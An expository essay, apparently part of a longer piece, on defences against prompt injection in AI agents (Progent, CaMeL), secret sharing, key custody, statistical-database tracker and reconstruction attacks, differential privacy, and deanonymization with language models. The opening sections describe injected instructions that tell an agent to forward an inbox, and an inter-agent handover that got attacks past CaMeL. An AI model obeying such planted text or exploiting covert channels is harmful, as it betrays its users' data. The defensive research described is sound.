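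A separate program, which uses logic rather than a language model, compares each new set of rules with the old one. The new rules take effect automatically unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them. If one of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the attempt because no rule allows the agent to send email. Even if the hidden text fooled the model that writes the rules into allowing email, someone would have to approve the change.

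Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On another test, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before.

These tests automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. The low figures are therefore evidence that the model wrote good rules, not that the approval step works. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6 per cent of the changes needed approval, few enough that a user might read them.

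*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that automatic updates still depend on a language model recognising malicious text. The logical comparison partly answers this objection, because a fooled model can't widen the rules without approval. But it doesn't detect rules that were too generous from the start. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of useful ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which to trust.

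### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides an AI agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. Another model reads the emails and web pages but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from, and can stop private data from being sent to someone who shouldn't have it.

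This resembles OpenSSH, where the process that handles unauthenticated users has almost no power. But CaMeL also withholds the emails from its more powerful part, the planner, because text the planner hasn't read can't change its plan. Need-to-know usually protects secrets, but here it protects the planner from being manipulated by emails that may not be secret.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while the agents completed a comparable number of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models in systems where one agent passes work to several others. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. But on a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks, CaMeL reduced the share that the agents completed by an average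 of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. In the example of the emailed list, it could not have planned to post to Slack, because only the email mentioned doing so. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. Better planners lose fewer tasks, but some problems can't be foreseen before the data is read.

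Whether the protection justifies completing fewer tasks depends on the model. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this test adding CaMeL reduced the number of tasks it completed without preventing any more attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is safe, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. Losing some tasks may be reasonable for an agent that can make large payments, but probably isn't for one that sorts newsletters.

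The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. One agent would correctly treat an email as untrusted, then paste a summary of it into its instructions to a second agent, which took everything in those instructions as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, so that the second agent's planner receives only the instructions. No attacks succeeded after that, but the share of maintenance tasks the agents completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points. One of the team also helped to create CaMeL, though the results are not favorable to it.

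Permissions can also combine across agents, much as harmless facts do. If one agent can read personnel files and another can email customers, neither alone can send the files outside the company, but together they may be able to. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how to find such combinations before a company deploys its agents.

### Limiting reach instead of knowledge

When an agent can do harm only through its tools, limiting what it can access is usually better than keeping it ignorant. An agent with no payroll credential can't use one to change a salary, however much it knows about payroll systems, and inferring that a credential exists doesn't give the agent possession of it. The protection still works if the agent knows all about it, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes that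 such limits should hold as agents grow more capable. That is true of the missing credential, but a more capable agent might find an error in the software that checks permissions or persuade a user to approve wider ones.

Limits on tools don't prevent harm from what a model writes. A model can explain a dangerous procedure without using any tools, and the person who asked can then carry it out. Progent does not cover attacks that change only the text an agent produces. It also can't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, an agent that has to choose and buy a product can be tricked into choosing the wrong one without breaking any rules.

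Limiting what an agent can read is a form of need-to-know, and it has to come first because the agent may later leak what it has read. Lampson worried that a program could hide a few digits in a bill, and an agent's choice of words across whole paragraphs could carry far more. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding that CaMeL itself could leak information when it retried a failed program, because whether the program failed could depend on private data. They also doubt that traditional methods of finding and narrowing covert channels will be enough for agents that act strategically.

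Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep no memory from one use to the next. Permissions set for each task limit what an agent can see during that task. But an agent that keeps notes may collect more over a month than any single task would have let it see. Erasing the notes would prevent this, but the user would have to explain the same things to the agent every time.

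## Secret sharing: dividing a key so that no holder knows it

Under least privilege, some person or program still has the authority to do each job. For the most dangerous jobs, such as signing for a whole company, an owner may not want anyone to hold that authority alone. Dividing it with physical locks is possible but clumsy. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five needs a lock that none of the five can open. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas under Shamir's scheme each scientist keeps one number.

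### How Shamir's scheme works

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, k points determine a polynomial of degree k−1, a formula whose highest power of x is k−1. The dealer, who splits the secret, makes it the constant term of such a polynomial, which is the polynomial's value at x = 0. He picks the other coefficients at random and gives each holder one point on the curve. Any k holders can then work out the formula and read off the secret.

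The dealer does all the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means dividing by the prime and keeping only the remainder. The remainders form a finite field, a set whose members can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) to give another member of the set. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

Suppose the secret is 13, the prime is 17, and any three of the five holders should be able to recover the secret. The dealer randomly draws 10 and 2, which gives f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². At x = 1 this equals 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17, so the first holder gets 8. The next four values are 41, 61, 85 and 113, so the other four holders get 7, 10, 0 and 11.

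Holders 1, 3 and 5 now want the secret. They know that the formula has the form a + bx + cx², so their shares give three equations (the 8c in the last is 25c, reduced):

- a + b + c = 8
- a + 3b + 9c = 10
- a + 5b + 8c = 11

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2b + 8c = 2. Subtracting the second from the third gives 2b − c = 1, or 2b + 16c = 1, because −1 and 16 are equal modulo 17. Subtracting 2b + 8c = 2 from this gives 8c = −1 = 16, so c is 2. Then b is 10 and a is 13.

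If holder 5 stays away, the other two have two equations for three unknowns. For any guess at the secret, exactly one formula fits both their shares, and it implies a different value for the share they lack. A few of the 17 cases:

| Guess at the secret | The only formula that fits shares 1 and 3 | Share 5 would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16x + 9x² | 16 |
| 1 | 1 + 9x + 15x² | 13 |
| 7 | 7 + x | 12 |
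| 13 | 13 + 10x + 2x² | 11 |
| 16 | 16 + 6x + 3x² | 2 |

The dealer was as likely to draw 16 and 9 as 10 and 2, so the two shares give their holders no reason to prefer one row to another. If the holders already suspected 13 because it is the owner's lucky number, they suspect it exactly as strongly as before. A faster computer or a discovery in mathematics wouldn't help them, because the secrecy doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve.

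The remainders are essential. In ordinary arithmetic, shares 1 and 3 would be 25 and 61. If the coefficients were non-negative whole numbers, those two shares would narrow the secret to 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19.

The mathematician George Blakley independently found a different scheme. Shamir's appeared as an MIT memo in May 1979, and Blakley presented his that June. As TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions* explains, the secret is one coordinate of a point, and each share is a hyperplane through that point. With a threshold of three, the shares are ordinary planes. Two planes meet in a line, which does not determine the coordinate, and three meet at the point. Shamir called this scheme "somewhat less efficient" than his own.

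Both schemes take up a lot of space, because each share must be as long as the secret. Blakley and Meadows write in *Security of Ramp Schemes* that recovering one word of secret takes k words of shares. Other ways of dividing data recover k words from k words, but provide almost no secrecy. The extra space is trivial for a key of a few dozen characters, but not for a file that fills a row of disks.

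### Why there is nothing to infer from

The guarantee comes from the random coefficients, which the dealer draws only for this purpose and independently of everything else. A holder therefore learns nothing about the secret from his share, however long he studies it and whatever outside information he has.

Secret sharing protects a record of a fact, which protects the fact itself only when the record is the only way to learn it. This is true of a randomly generated key, but facts about the world can be inferred from other facts. Suppose the managers of office XYZ had written down its secret specialty and split the record among seven people, any five of whom could reconstruct it. The shares would be safe, but someone could still have worked out the specialty from the phone book and the list of staff degrees. Similarly, a government could split the only copy of a bomb design among several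 holders, but the physicists at Livermore never needed the copy.

A key is only as unpredictable as the process that generated it. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) describes how two NSA engineers in the late 1990s generated "seeds" for the elliptic curves, a kind of mathematical formula, that much of the internet's encryption uses. Nobody could later remember how they had done it, and some people suspected a trick. In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that used the time as its starting value. This did no harm, because the seeds were never meant to be secret. But if a dealer drew his coefficients that way, an attacker with only two of the three shares he needed could recover the secret. With numbers of realistic size, he could try all 86,400 seconds of the day, generate the coefficients for each and keep the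 ones that fitted both shares.

The scheme also shows why Quist's sum, in which any number of harmless items adds up to no harm, is wrong. One or two shares reveal nothing, but any three reveal the whole secret. An official who judged each of the five shares separately would correctly find each one harmless, release them all and give away the secret. The keystone principle, which requires at least one key piece to stay secret, doesn't help either, because no share is more important than another and withholding one still releases four. To protect the secret, the official would have to withhold three of the five.

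Quist could fairly reply that nobody builds military secrets this way. Real items usually overlap, and each gives a small hint, as the reports of failed circuits did. So the example shows that checking the items one at a time can't establish that a list is safe, but it doesn't show how dangerous any particular list is.

### Choosing a threshold

Shares can go missing, and holders can collude by secretly pooling them. A higher threshold makes collusion harder but loss more serious. Shamir recommends having one fewer than twice as many shares as the threshold, which gives five shares for a threshold of three. If a fire then destroyed two shares and a thief read two of the remaining three, the owner could still recover the secret, and the thief would know nothing about it.

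A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. The dealer can guard against this by drawing a new polynomial with the same constant term and replacing everyone's shares. Old and new shares lie on different curves, so they can't be combined to recover the secret. The secret stays the same, so the systems that use it don't have to change.

A holder can also cheat during recovery. Suppose holder 5 hands in 0 instead of his real share, 11. The group solves its equations and gets 11 as the secret, and with only three shares the honest holders can't tell that this is wrong. If the cheat knows who the other two holders are, he can work out that each 1 he took off his share took 11 off the answer, and correct it to 13. Only he then knows the secret. Checking against a fourth share would expose the cheating.

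### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. According to ICANN's *Inside the Room*, a chain of digital signatures lets devices check that nobody has altered this data, and the root key is at the top of the chain. If the chain failed, users could end up on malicious sites without realising it. ICANN coordinates the system, and its IANA functions include looking after the key.

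The key is a chosen number, so IANA can replace it. This is slow because computers everywhere have to learn to trust the new key. In the latest change, according to slides from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, the new key was published in January 2025 and was due to start signing in October 2026. Losing the key without warning would therefore be serious.

The working copies of the key are inside tamper-resistant machines at two guarded sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes how staff encrypt the backups with a second key, the storage master key, and lock them in safes at the sites. IANA divides the master key among seven people. Each holds a share on a smartcard, sealed in a tamper-evident bag in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and must prove once a year that they still have it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*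 (2025) requires five of the seven shares to rebuild the master key.

Five dishonest holders could rebuild the master key, but they would not have the backups it decrypts and could not enter the sites without an escort. They would also have to find one another and agree. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists holders from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States, and people directly affiliated with ICANN are not eligible.

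Because the holders are independent, no contract obliges them to attend. Recovering the master key takes at least 14 people, including five of the seven holders, and issuing new shares requires all seven. Routine signing needs nine people and none of the holders, so the arrangement is a burden mainly when something has gone wrong.

Holders can also die or become unreachable. Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher who had held a share since 2010, died in April 2021, and IANA lists his successor as starting in 2022. In September 2021 IANA added a procedure for a holder who becomes unavailable. Staff try every known way of contacting the holder, who should already have named an emergency contact, and try to get the share back. If the bag might have been opened, they should treat the share as compromised. Otherwise they can give it to someone new. Because any five of the seven shares are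 enough, the backups remain usable during this process unless three or more shares are missing at once.

IANA (2026) reports that the root key's management has passed sixteen audits in a row without exceptions. These audits are good evidence that people follow the procedures, but weaker evidence of how quickly five volunteers could assemble in an emergency.

### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, set a threshold that left less room for error. In autumn 2025 its members voted for seven directors and officers using the online voting system Helios. Three trustees each had a private key, and decrypting the result required all three keys. In *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, Turner quotes the association's explanation that this requirement prevented any two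 trustees from colluding to decide the outcome or read individual votes.

Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees did their part of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association cancelled the election and held it again from 21 November to 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee. The association announced a threshold of two out of three trustees for the rerun, and written procedures for looking after keys.

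As heise online's *WTF* points out, the association had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The new threshold reverses that choice, since two trustees are now enough to collude. A reader commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) suggested requiring three out of five keys instead, so that cheating would still take three people but the election would survive two lost keys.

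To see how much the choice matters, suppose that each trustee has a 5 per cent chance of losing a key and a 5 per cent chance of being willing to cheat, independently of the others.

| Threshold | Chance that lost keys block the result | Chance that enough trustees would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

Requiring three out of five trustees is better than two out of three on both counts. It is worse against cheating than three out of three, because any of ten possible trios could collude. It also requires recruiting two more trustees. There may also have been a technical obstacle. The podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025) says that Helios did not yet support thresholds below the full number of trustees, although the method had been known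 for decades.

The figures depend heavily on the trustees being independent of one another. Trustees who work for the same employer may face the same pressure, and those who keep their keys on the same kind of device may lose them in the same way. IANA's choice of holders from six countries probably protects the root key as much as its threshold of five.

### Computing with shares

Holders can also calculate with secrets that none of them knows. Suppose Ann's secret is the 13 from the earlier example and Bob's is 2. Bob shares his with the formula 2 + 5x + x², which gives holders 1, 3 and 5 the shares 8, 9 and 1. Each holder adds Bob's share to Ann's, and the results modulo 17 are 16, 2 and 12. These lie on a curve whose constant term is 15, the sum of the two secrets. The holders can publish 15 without anyone rebuilding the 13 or the 2.

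But Bob knows that he put in 2, so he can subtract it from the total and learn Ann's number, even though the calculation itself revealed nothing. Cryptographers have extended this method, called secure multi-party computation, from addition to any calculation, and the same limit applies. The method hides the inputs and the intermediate steps, but not what people can infer from the result, so someone has to decide separately whether the result is safe to publish.

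Helios has this limit too. It adds up the votes while they are encrypted, and the trustees then decrypt only the total. If everyone votes for the same candidate, the total shows how each person voted. The trustees could also decrypt the individual ballots if they all agreed to, so voters rely on at least one trustee refusing.

### Splitting control of an AI model

An AI model's weights are a long list of numbers, so several organisations could in principle split them into shares, as they would a key. But each share would be as large as the model, and the organisations would have to rebuild the model to run it. Whoever controlled the computer could then copy it. Multi-party computation would avoid the rebuilding, as would homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but both are far slower than running the model normally.

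In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed a method that needs less computation. Each party holds a different part of the weights, and they have to cooperate to run or train the model. This is closer to cutting a safe combination in half than to Shamir's scheme, because each part is an actual piece of the model. A party can bypass the others by keeping its own part and training a replacement for the rest.

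The DeepMind team measured how much training the party would need to replace the missing weights if it also had all the original training data, or the simulator the model had learned in. They tested image-recognition and game-playing models. The number of missing weights mattered less than their type and position in the model. Replacing the missing part was harder for the game-playing models, because the party had no recordings of the trained model's play to learn from. Martic and colleagues concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

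A split model therefore becomes less secure as training gets cheaper, whereas Shamir's guarantee will be as good in fifty years as it is today. A party whose part is worth little now might be able to afford to finish the model in a few years.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research needs, found relatively little work on splitting models for shared control. A similar method called SplitNN, also from 2018, was mainly intended to keep data private. The survey suggested multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption and secure hardware as alternatives, but called for basic demonstrations of each and described the hardware approach as still hypothetical. If running an encrypted model required every party's private key, one lost key could make the model unusable, just as one lost key left the IACR unable to decrypt its election result.

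These methods would limit who can run a model. They could stop a thief who copied one company's servers, or an executive who wanted to use the model without the board's consent. They wouldn't limit what the model knows. Once enough parties agree to run it, its users can ask about anything it learned in training.

A developer could also split a password among several AI agents so that no agent could use it alone. That would limit each agent's authority. But if the agents were copies of one model, the same hidden instruction might fool them all, so five agents might offer little more protection than one.

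## Statistical databases: private facts recovered from permitted answers

When Ann and Bob published the sum of their secret numbers, Bob could subtract his own and learn Ann's. Organisations that publish statistics about many people have the same problem. A hospital may want researchers to know how many patients had a disease but not which ones, and a census is pointless unless somebody publishes the totals.

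A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as counts and averages, but withholds individual records. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* notes that an ordinary database can also work this way for some users. For example, the payroll office can open any employee's record, while a planner can only ask for statistics. But *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, by Denning and Schlorer, points out that harmless-looking statistics contain small traces of the records behind them, and that someone who compares enough statistics can recover a record.

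### The tracker

Suppose a firm's database holds the salaries of 12 employees. Five are physicists, and only one of those five is a woman. Asking for the total salary of female physicists would reveal her pay, so the database refuses questions about groups of fewer than two people. It also has to refuse questions about groups of more than ten. Otherwise someone could ask for the total for all 12 employees, then the total for everyone except female physicists, and subtract.

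With both limits in place, the planner asks for the physicists' total, which is $410,000, and the male physicists' total, which is $320,000. The database answers both questions because the groups have five and four members. The difference, $90,000, is what the only female physicist earns.

In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz worked through a similar example with 12 university employees. A tracker is a permitted group that helps someone calculate the answer for a forbidden one, as "male physicists" does here. This tracker works only against one woman, and the planner needs to know her sex and profession to think of it. Denning and colleagues showed that a single "general tracker" can work against everybody in the database.

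In this firm, "men" is a general tracker. Suppose the seven men earn $560,000 in total and the five women $400,000. The planner adds these to get the payroll, $960,000, which the database would have refused to give him. He then asks for the total for everyone who is a man or a female physicist ($650,000), and for everyone who is a woman or a female physicist ($400,000). These two groups include the female physicist twice and everyone else once, so adding their totals and subtracting the payroll leaves her salary, $90,000. The same method works for any group that is too small to ask about directly.

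In general, let n be the number of records, k the smallest permitted group and q(C) the total for a group C with fewer than k members. For a tracker T,

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

The database will answer every question on the right if T has between 2k and n − 2k members, which here means between four and eight. Such groups are easy to guess. Denning and colleagues cite a finding that, when people's characteristics are evenly spread, often more than 99 per cent of possible groups are trackers. Raising the minimum doesn't help much. When it is too high for any general tracker to exist, an attacker can still use two groups together. This works until the minimum exceeds a third of the database, and by then the database refuses most of the questions that make it useful. Denning and colleagues concluded that nobody can promise both complete secrecy for individuals and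 exact statistics for any group a user chooses.

### Keeping a record of questions

Each of the planner's questions was harmless on its own, so checking them one at a time could not have stopped him. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, noted that even sophisticated access controls kept no history of the information they had already given out. An obvious remedy is auditing, where the database records every question and refuses any that would complete a calculation like the planner's. After giving him the total for physicists, it would refuse him the total for male physicists.

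Two users can get around this by asking one question each and comparing answers. The database could treat all its users as one person, but then the first few users' questions would limit what everyone else could ask.

Outside knowledge is harder to deal with, because an administrator can't record what users learned somewhere else. The four male physicists know their own salaries. If they add these up, they need only the physicists' total to find out what their colleague earns, and the log will show one ordinary question.

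Refusals can also give information away. Suppose a user knows that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol is $90,000, and asks for the highest among Ann and Bob. If that figure is lower, the answer would show that Carol earns $90,000, so the database refuses. If it is also $90,000, the database answers, because the answer doesn't reveal Carol's salary. A user who understands this rule can learn Carol's salary from a refusal. To prevent this, the database has to decide whether to refuse without looking at the salaries, so it also has to refuse some harmless questions.

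### Multilevel military databases

Armed forces faced the problem of inference when they tried to store secrets of several levels in one database. A multilevel database labels each item with a classification and shows users only the items their clearance covers. Unlike the planner, a user of this kind of database can see some individual records in full but should learn nothing about others.

Subtraction can also reveal secret information. If the amount of fuel delivered to an airbase is unclassified, and so is the amount used by every squadron except one, anyone can work out roughly how much the secret squadron is flying. Other leaks come from rules that connect one fact to another. If the database shows officers' ranks but hides their pay, and pay depends only on rank, someone who knows what one major earns knows what every major earns.

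Rules that keep a database consistent can also leak secrets. Suppose a clerk without clearance tries to enter a flight numbered 127, and the database rejects it because a secret flight already has that number. The clerk then learns that a secret flight exists. If the database accepts the entry, it holds two flights with the same number, and cleared staff have to know which to believe. Designers call this duplication polyinstantiation. It can also be deliberate, since a cover story like the one for office XYZ is a false entry stored alongside the true one.

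Designers can look for these connections in advance and raise the classification of one item in each chain, but the people who order fuel for the airbase may then need a clearance to see how much each squadron uses. The search also covers only connections that somebody has written down, so it will miss a person outside the fence who counts take-offs through binoculars.

### Reconstruction from inaccurate answers

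Another defence is to give slightly wrong answers. If each of the planner's totals were off by a separate random amount, subtracting one from the other would give only a rough idea of the woman's salary. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors have to be. They found that if a database gives fairly accurate answers to enough questions, someone can use them to reconstruct nearly all its records.

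Suppose the database records whether each of n people has a disease, and an attacker can ask how many people in any group have it. Every answer is within E of the truth. The attacker looks for a list of who has the disease whose counts are within E of every answer. Such a list must exist, because the true list is one.

The attacker's list may wrongly mark some people as ill. The list counts everyone in this group as ill, while the true count is zero. Both counts are within E of the database's answer for the group, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to the people he wrongly marks as healthy, so his list contains at most 4E mistakes. If there are 10,000 people and every answer is accurate to within 100, he is right about at least 96 per cent of them.

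This attack requires asking about every possible group, which is infeasible even for a few hundred people. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version. If the errors are o(√n), meaning they become negligible compared with √n as n grows, the attacker can recover all but o(n) of the records in a feasible amount of computing time by asking O(n log² n) questions about random groups. Later researchers showed that a similar attack works even if almost 24 per cent of the answers are completely wrong.

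The square root of 10,000 is 100, and the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses typically differs from 5,000 by about 50 through chance alone. A database that answers this many questions therefore needs errors of roughly the size that survey statisticians already accept. Judges had accepted the mosaic theory largely on the word of intelligence officials, but for statistics like these it is a theorem that specifies how many pieces of information are enough.

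### The 2010 census

In the 2010s the US Census Bureau tested whether reconstruction worked on its own published tables. Federal law requires the bureau to keep people's answers confidential. For the 2010 census it swapped some households' records between locations, then published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. Most of the tables covered individual census blocks, some of which have one resident. The bureau was much stricter about publishing individual records because it assumed, as other statistical agencies did, that totals were safer. It released only a 10 per cent sample of records and identified locations only by areas of at least 100,000 people.

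Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Each published figure gives the number of people in an area who fit some description, so it can be written as an equation. Standard software can search for a list of people that satisfies all the equations for a block. For one Alabama block with 16 residents, the tables give the number of men and women in each age group, the number of residents of each race, and the ages and sexes within each race. Only one list of 16 people fits these figures, and it includes exactly one man aged 67 to 69, who is white and not Hispanic.

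For every block, the team also calculated how much two lists could differ and still fit the tables. In 70 per cent of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list was possible. Nationwide, at most 20.1 per cent of the reconstructed records could have the wrong sex, age group, race or ethnicity. An attacker could do the same calculations with public data and so learn which blocks he had reconstructed exactly.

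The reconstructed records have no names. To add them, the attacker needs another file that lists people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Abowd and colleagues tried this with commercial data bought around 2010, and with a better file made from the census itself. Only 37 per cent of the usable commercial records agreed with the census on who lived in a block and on their sex and age group.

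The team focused on people who were the only one of their sex and age group in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. In the blocks with an exact solution, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million of these people with 95 per cent accuracy.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) disputed an earlier claim by the bureau's researchers that an attacker could re-identify 179 million people, about 58 per cent of the population. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving the records different identities. Results from one reconstruction therefore prove little unless someone shows that it is the only one possible. Abowd and colleagues showed this for the 97 million people, but only for their age groups, not their exact ages.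 Muralidhar's point still has some force for the other blocks, although their possible lists can't differ very much overall.

An attacker may not need a unique solution either. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* points to a method by Travis Dick and colleagues that ranks reconstructed records by confidence. The attacker reconstructs the data many times and trusts the records that keep appearing.

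Other critics, including Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, said that the attack was no better than guessing. If everyone else in a block is white, guessing that the remaining resident is white will usually be right, even without the census tables. This is a good objection to the figure of 179 million, but not to the 3.4 million. They differ from most of their neighbours, so a guess based on the neighbours would be wrong.

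Someone who knows a person's name and address may well know their race too, so the harm in these cases may be small. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same approach could reveal that a couple is in a same-sex marriage or that a child is adopted, but they did not test this. Many of them worked for the bureau, which had already replaced its old system and had reason to show that the old one was inadequate. However, anyone can check their central finding by repeating the reconstruction with public tables.

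### Why no useful release is harmless to everyone

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this standard.

Her example treats a person's exact height as sensitive information. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells him little until he gets the average heights of women of different nationalities from a database. He can then work out Gross's exact height, even if the database contains no record of her.

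More formally, if a method of publishing data teaches people something they couldn't have predicted, then under any reasonable definition of a privacy breach, some auxiliary information lets an attacker commit a breach when combined with the published data but is nearly useless without it. The proof constructs this information by disguising a secret with something the data will teach, much like splitting a digit into two shares. In Dwork's example, "two inches shorter" is one share and the average height is the other. A statistical agency can't withhold its share because its purpose is to publish numbers like the average.

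Dwork and Naor's *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* shows that the result holds under very general assumptions about databases, usefulness and privacy breaches.

The theorem shows only that such convenient auxiliary information could exist, not that any attacker has it. But ordinary cases have the same structure. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise the premiums of a man it knows to be a smoker. The study has harmed him whether or not he took part in it, and few people would say the researchers should have kept it secret. Dalenius's standard would forbid this kind of discovery, which seems a good reason to want a different standard.

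### Differential privacy

Dwork's alternative is to limit the extra risk that a person runs by being in the database. Suppose a method M publishes statistics with some random error. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except that one of them includes one more person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

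When ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely, and when ε is 1, at most about 2.7 times. This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, because it restricts how much one person's record can change his odds. It doesn't protect Terry Gross's height, but the attacker would have learned that whether or not she took part.

A standard way to achieve this for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is usually close to zero but occasionally large. The typical error is about 1.4 divided by ε. Salary totals need larger errors because one person can change a total by a whole salary. If nobody in the firm could earn more than $200,000, the typical error in a total with ε at 1 is about $280,000. The planner's subtraction would give $90,000 with an error of around $400,000, so he would learn almost nothing about the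 woman's pay. He would also learn almost nothing about the physicists' total. In a company with a million employees, an error of $280,000 in the payroll would hardly matter.

Privacy losses add up over repeated questions. If one answer can multiply the attacker's odds by e^0.1, two can multiply them by e^0.2 and ten by e^1. A database therefore needs a privacy budget, a limit on total ε at which it stops answering. Because users can pool their answers, and their losses then add up too, one budget has to cover everybody.

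Answering 1,000 different counts with a total ε of 1 leaves 0.001 for each, which raises the typical error in each count to about 1,400. More refined methods accept a tiny chance of a larger privacy loss so that the error grows only with the square root of the number of questions. About n questions then need errors of around √n, which is close to the minimum that Dinur and Nissim found, so a cleverer design can't avoid most of the error.

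The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues found that suppressing more tables or exchanging more households' records would either fail to stop the reconstruction or make the data too inaccurate for redrawing electoral districts. But to keep the data accurate, the bureau chose a large ε, 19.61 for the redistricting figures. Taken alone, that value would allow one person's record to make some results more than 300 million times as likely. The formula describes the worst case, and the known attacks fail in tests, but a guarantee this weak gives little assurance about untried attacks.

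### Language models and anonymous authors

The census attack relied on neat tables, as did a well-known attack on Netflix, in which researchers matched anonymous customers' ratings to public profiles on a film website. Most of what people write online is ordinary prose, and identifying the author used to require an investigator to read it all. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this work.

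They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from what these users had written, and gave a summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

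They also tried the agent on 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had no list of names to check against.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the 67 per cent may be too high, because people who link an account to their real name are not trying to hide and probably reveal more than people who are. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for other people. Even so, a person named as the author is less likely to be the right one when the real author has left little to find.

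A larger test compared language models with older methods at matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of the proposed matches were correct, the language models found 45.1 per cent of the true matches, while a version of the Netflix attack found 0.1 per cent.

Another test showed the effect of aggregation. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles, according to the forum where they were posted, and used models to try to match the profiles. When 90 per cent of the proposed matches had to be correct, the models matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

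Lermen and colleagues think that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly lower the cost. That is a large change for most people, because few had an enemy who would pay an investigator for hours of work, while many more people can afford the few dollars it takes to use a model.

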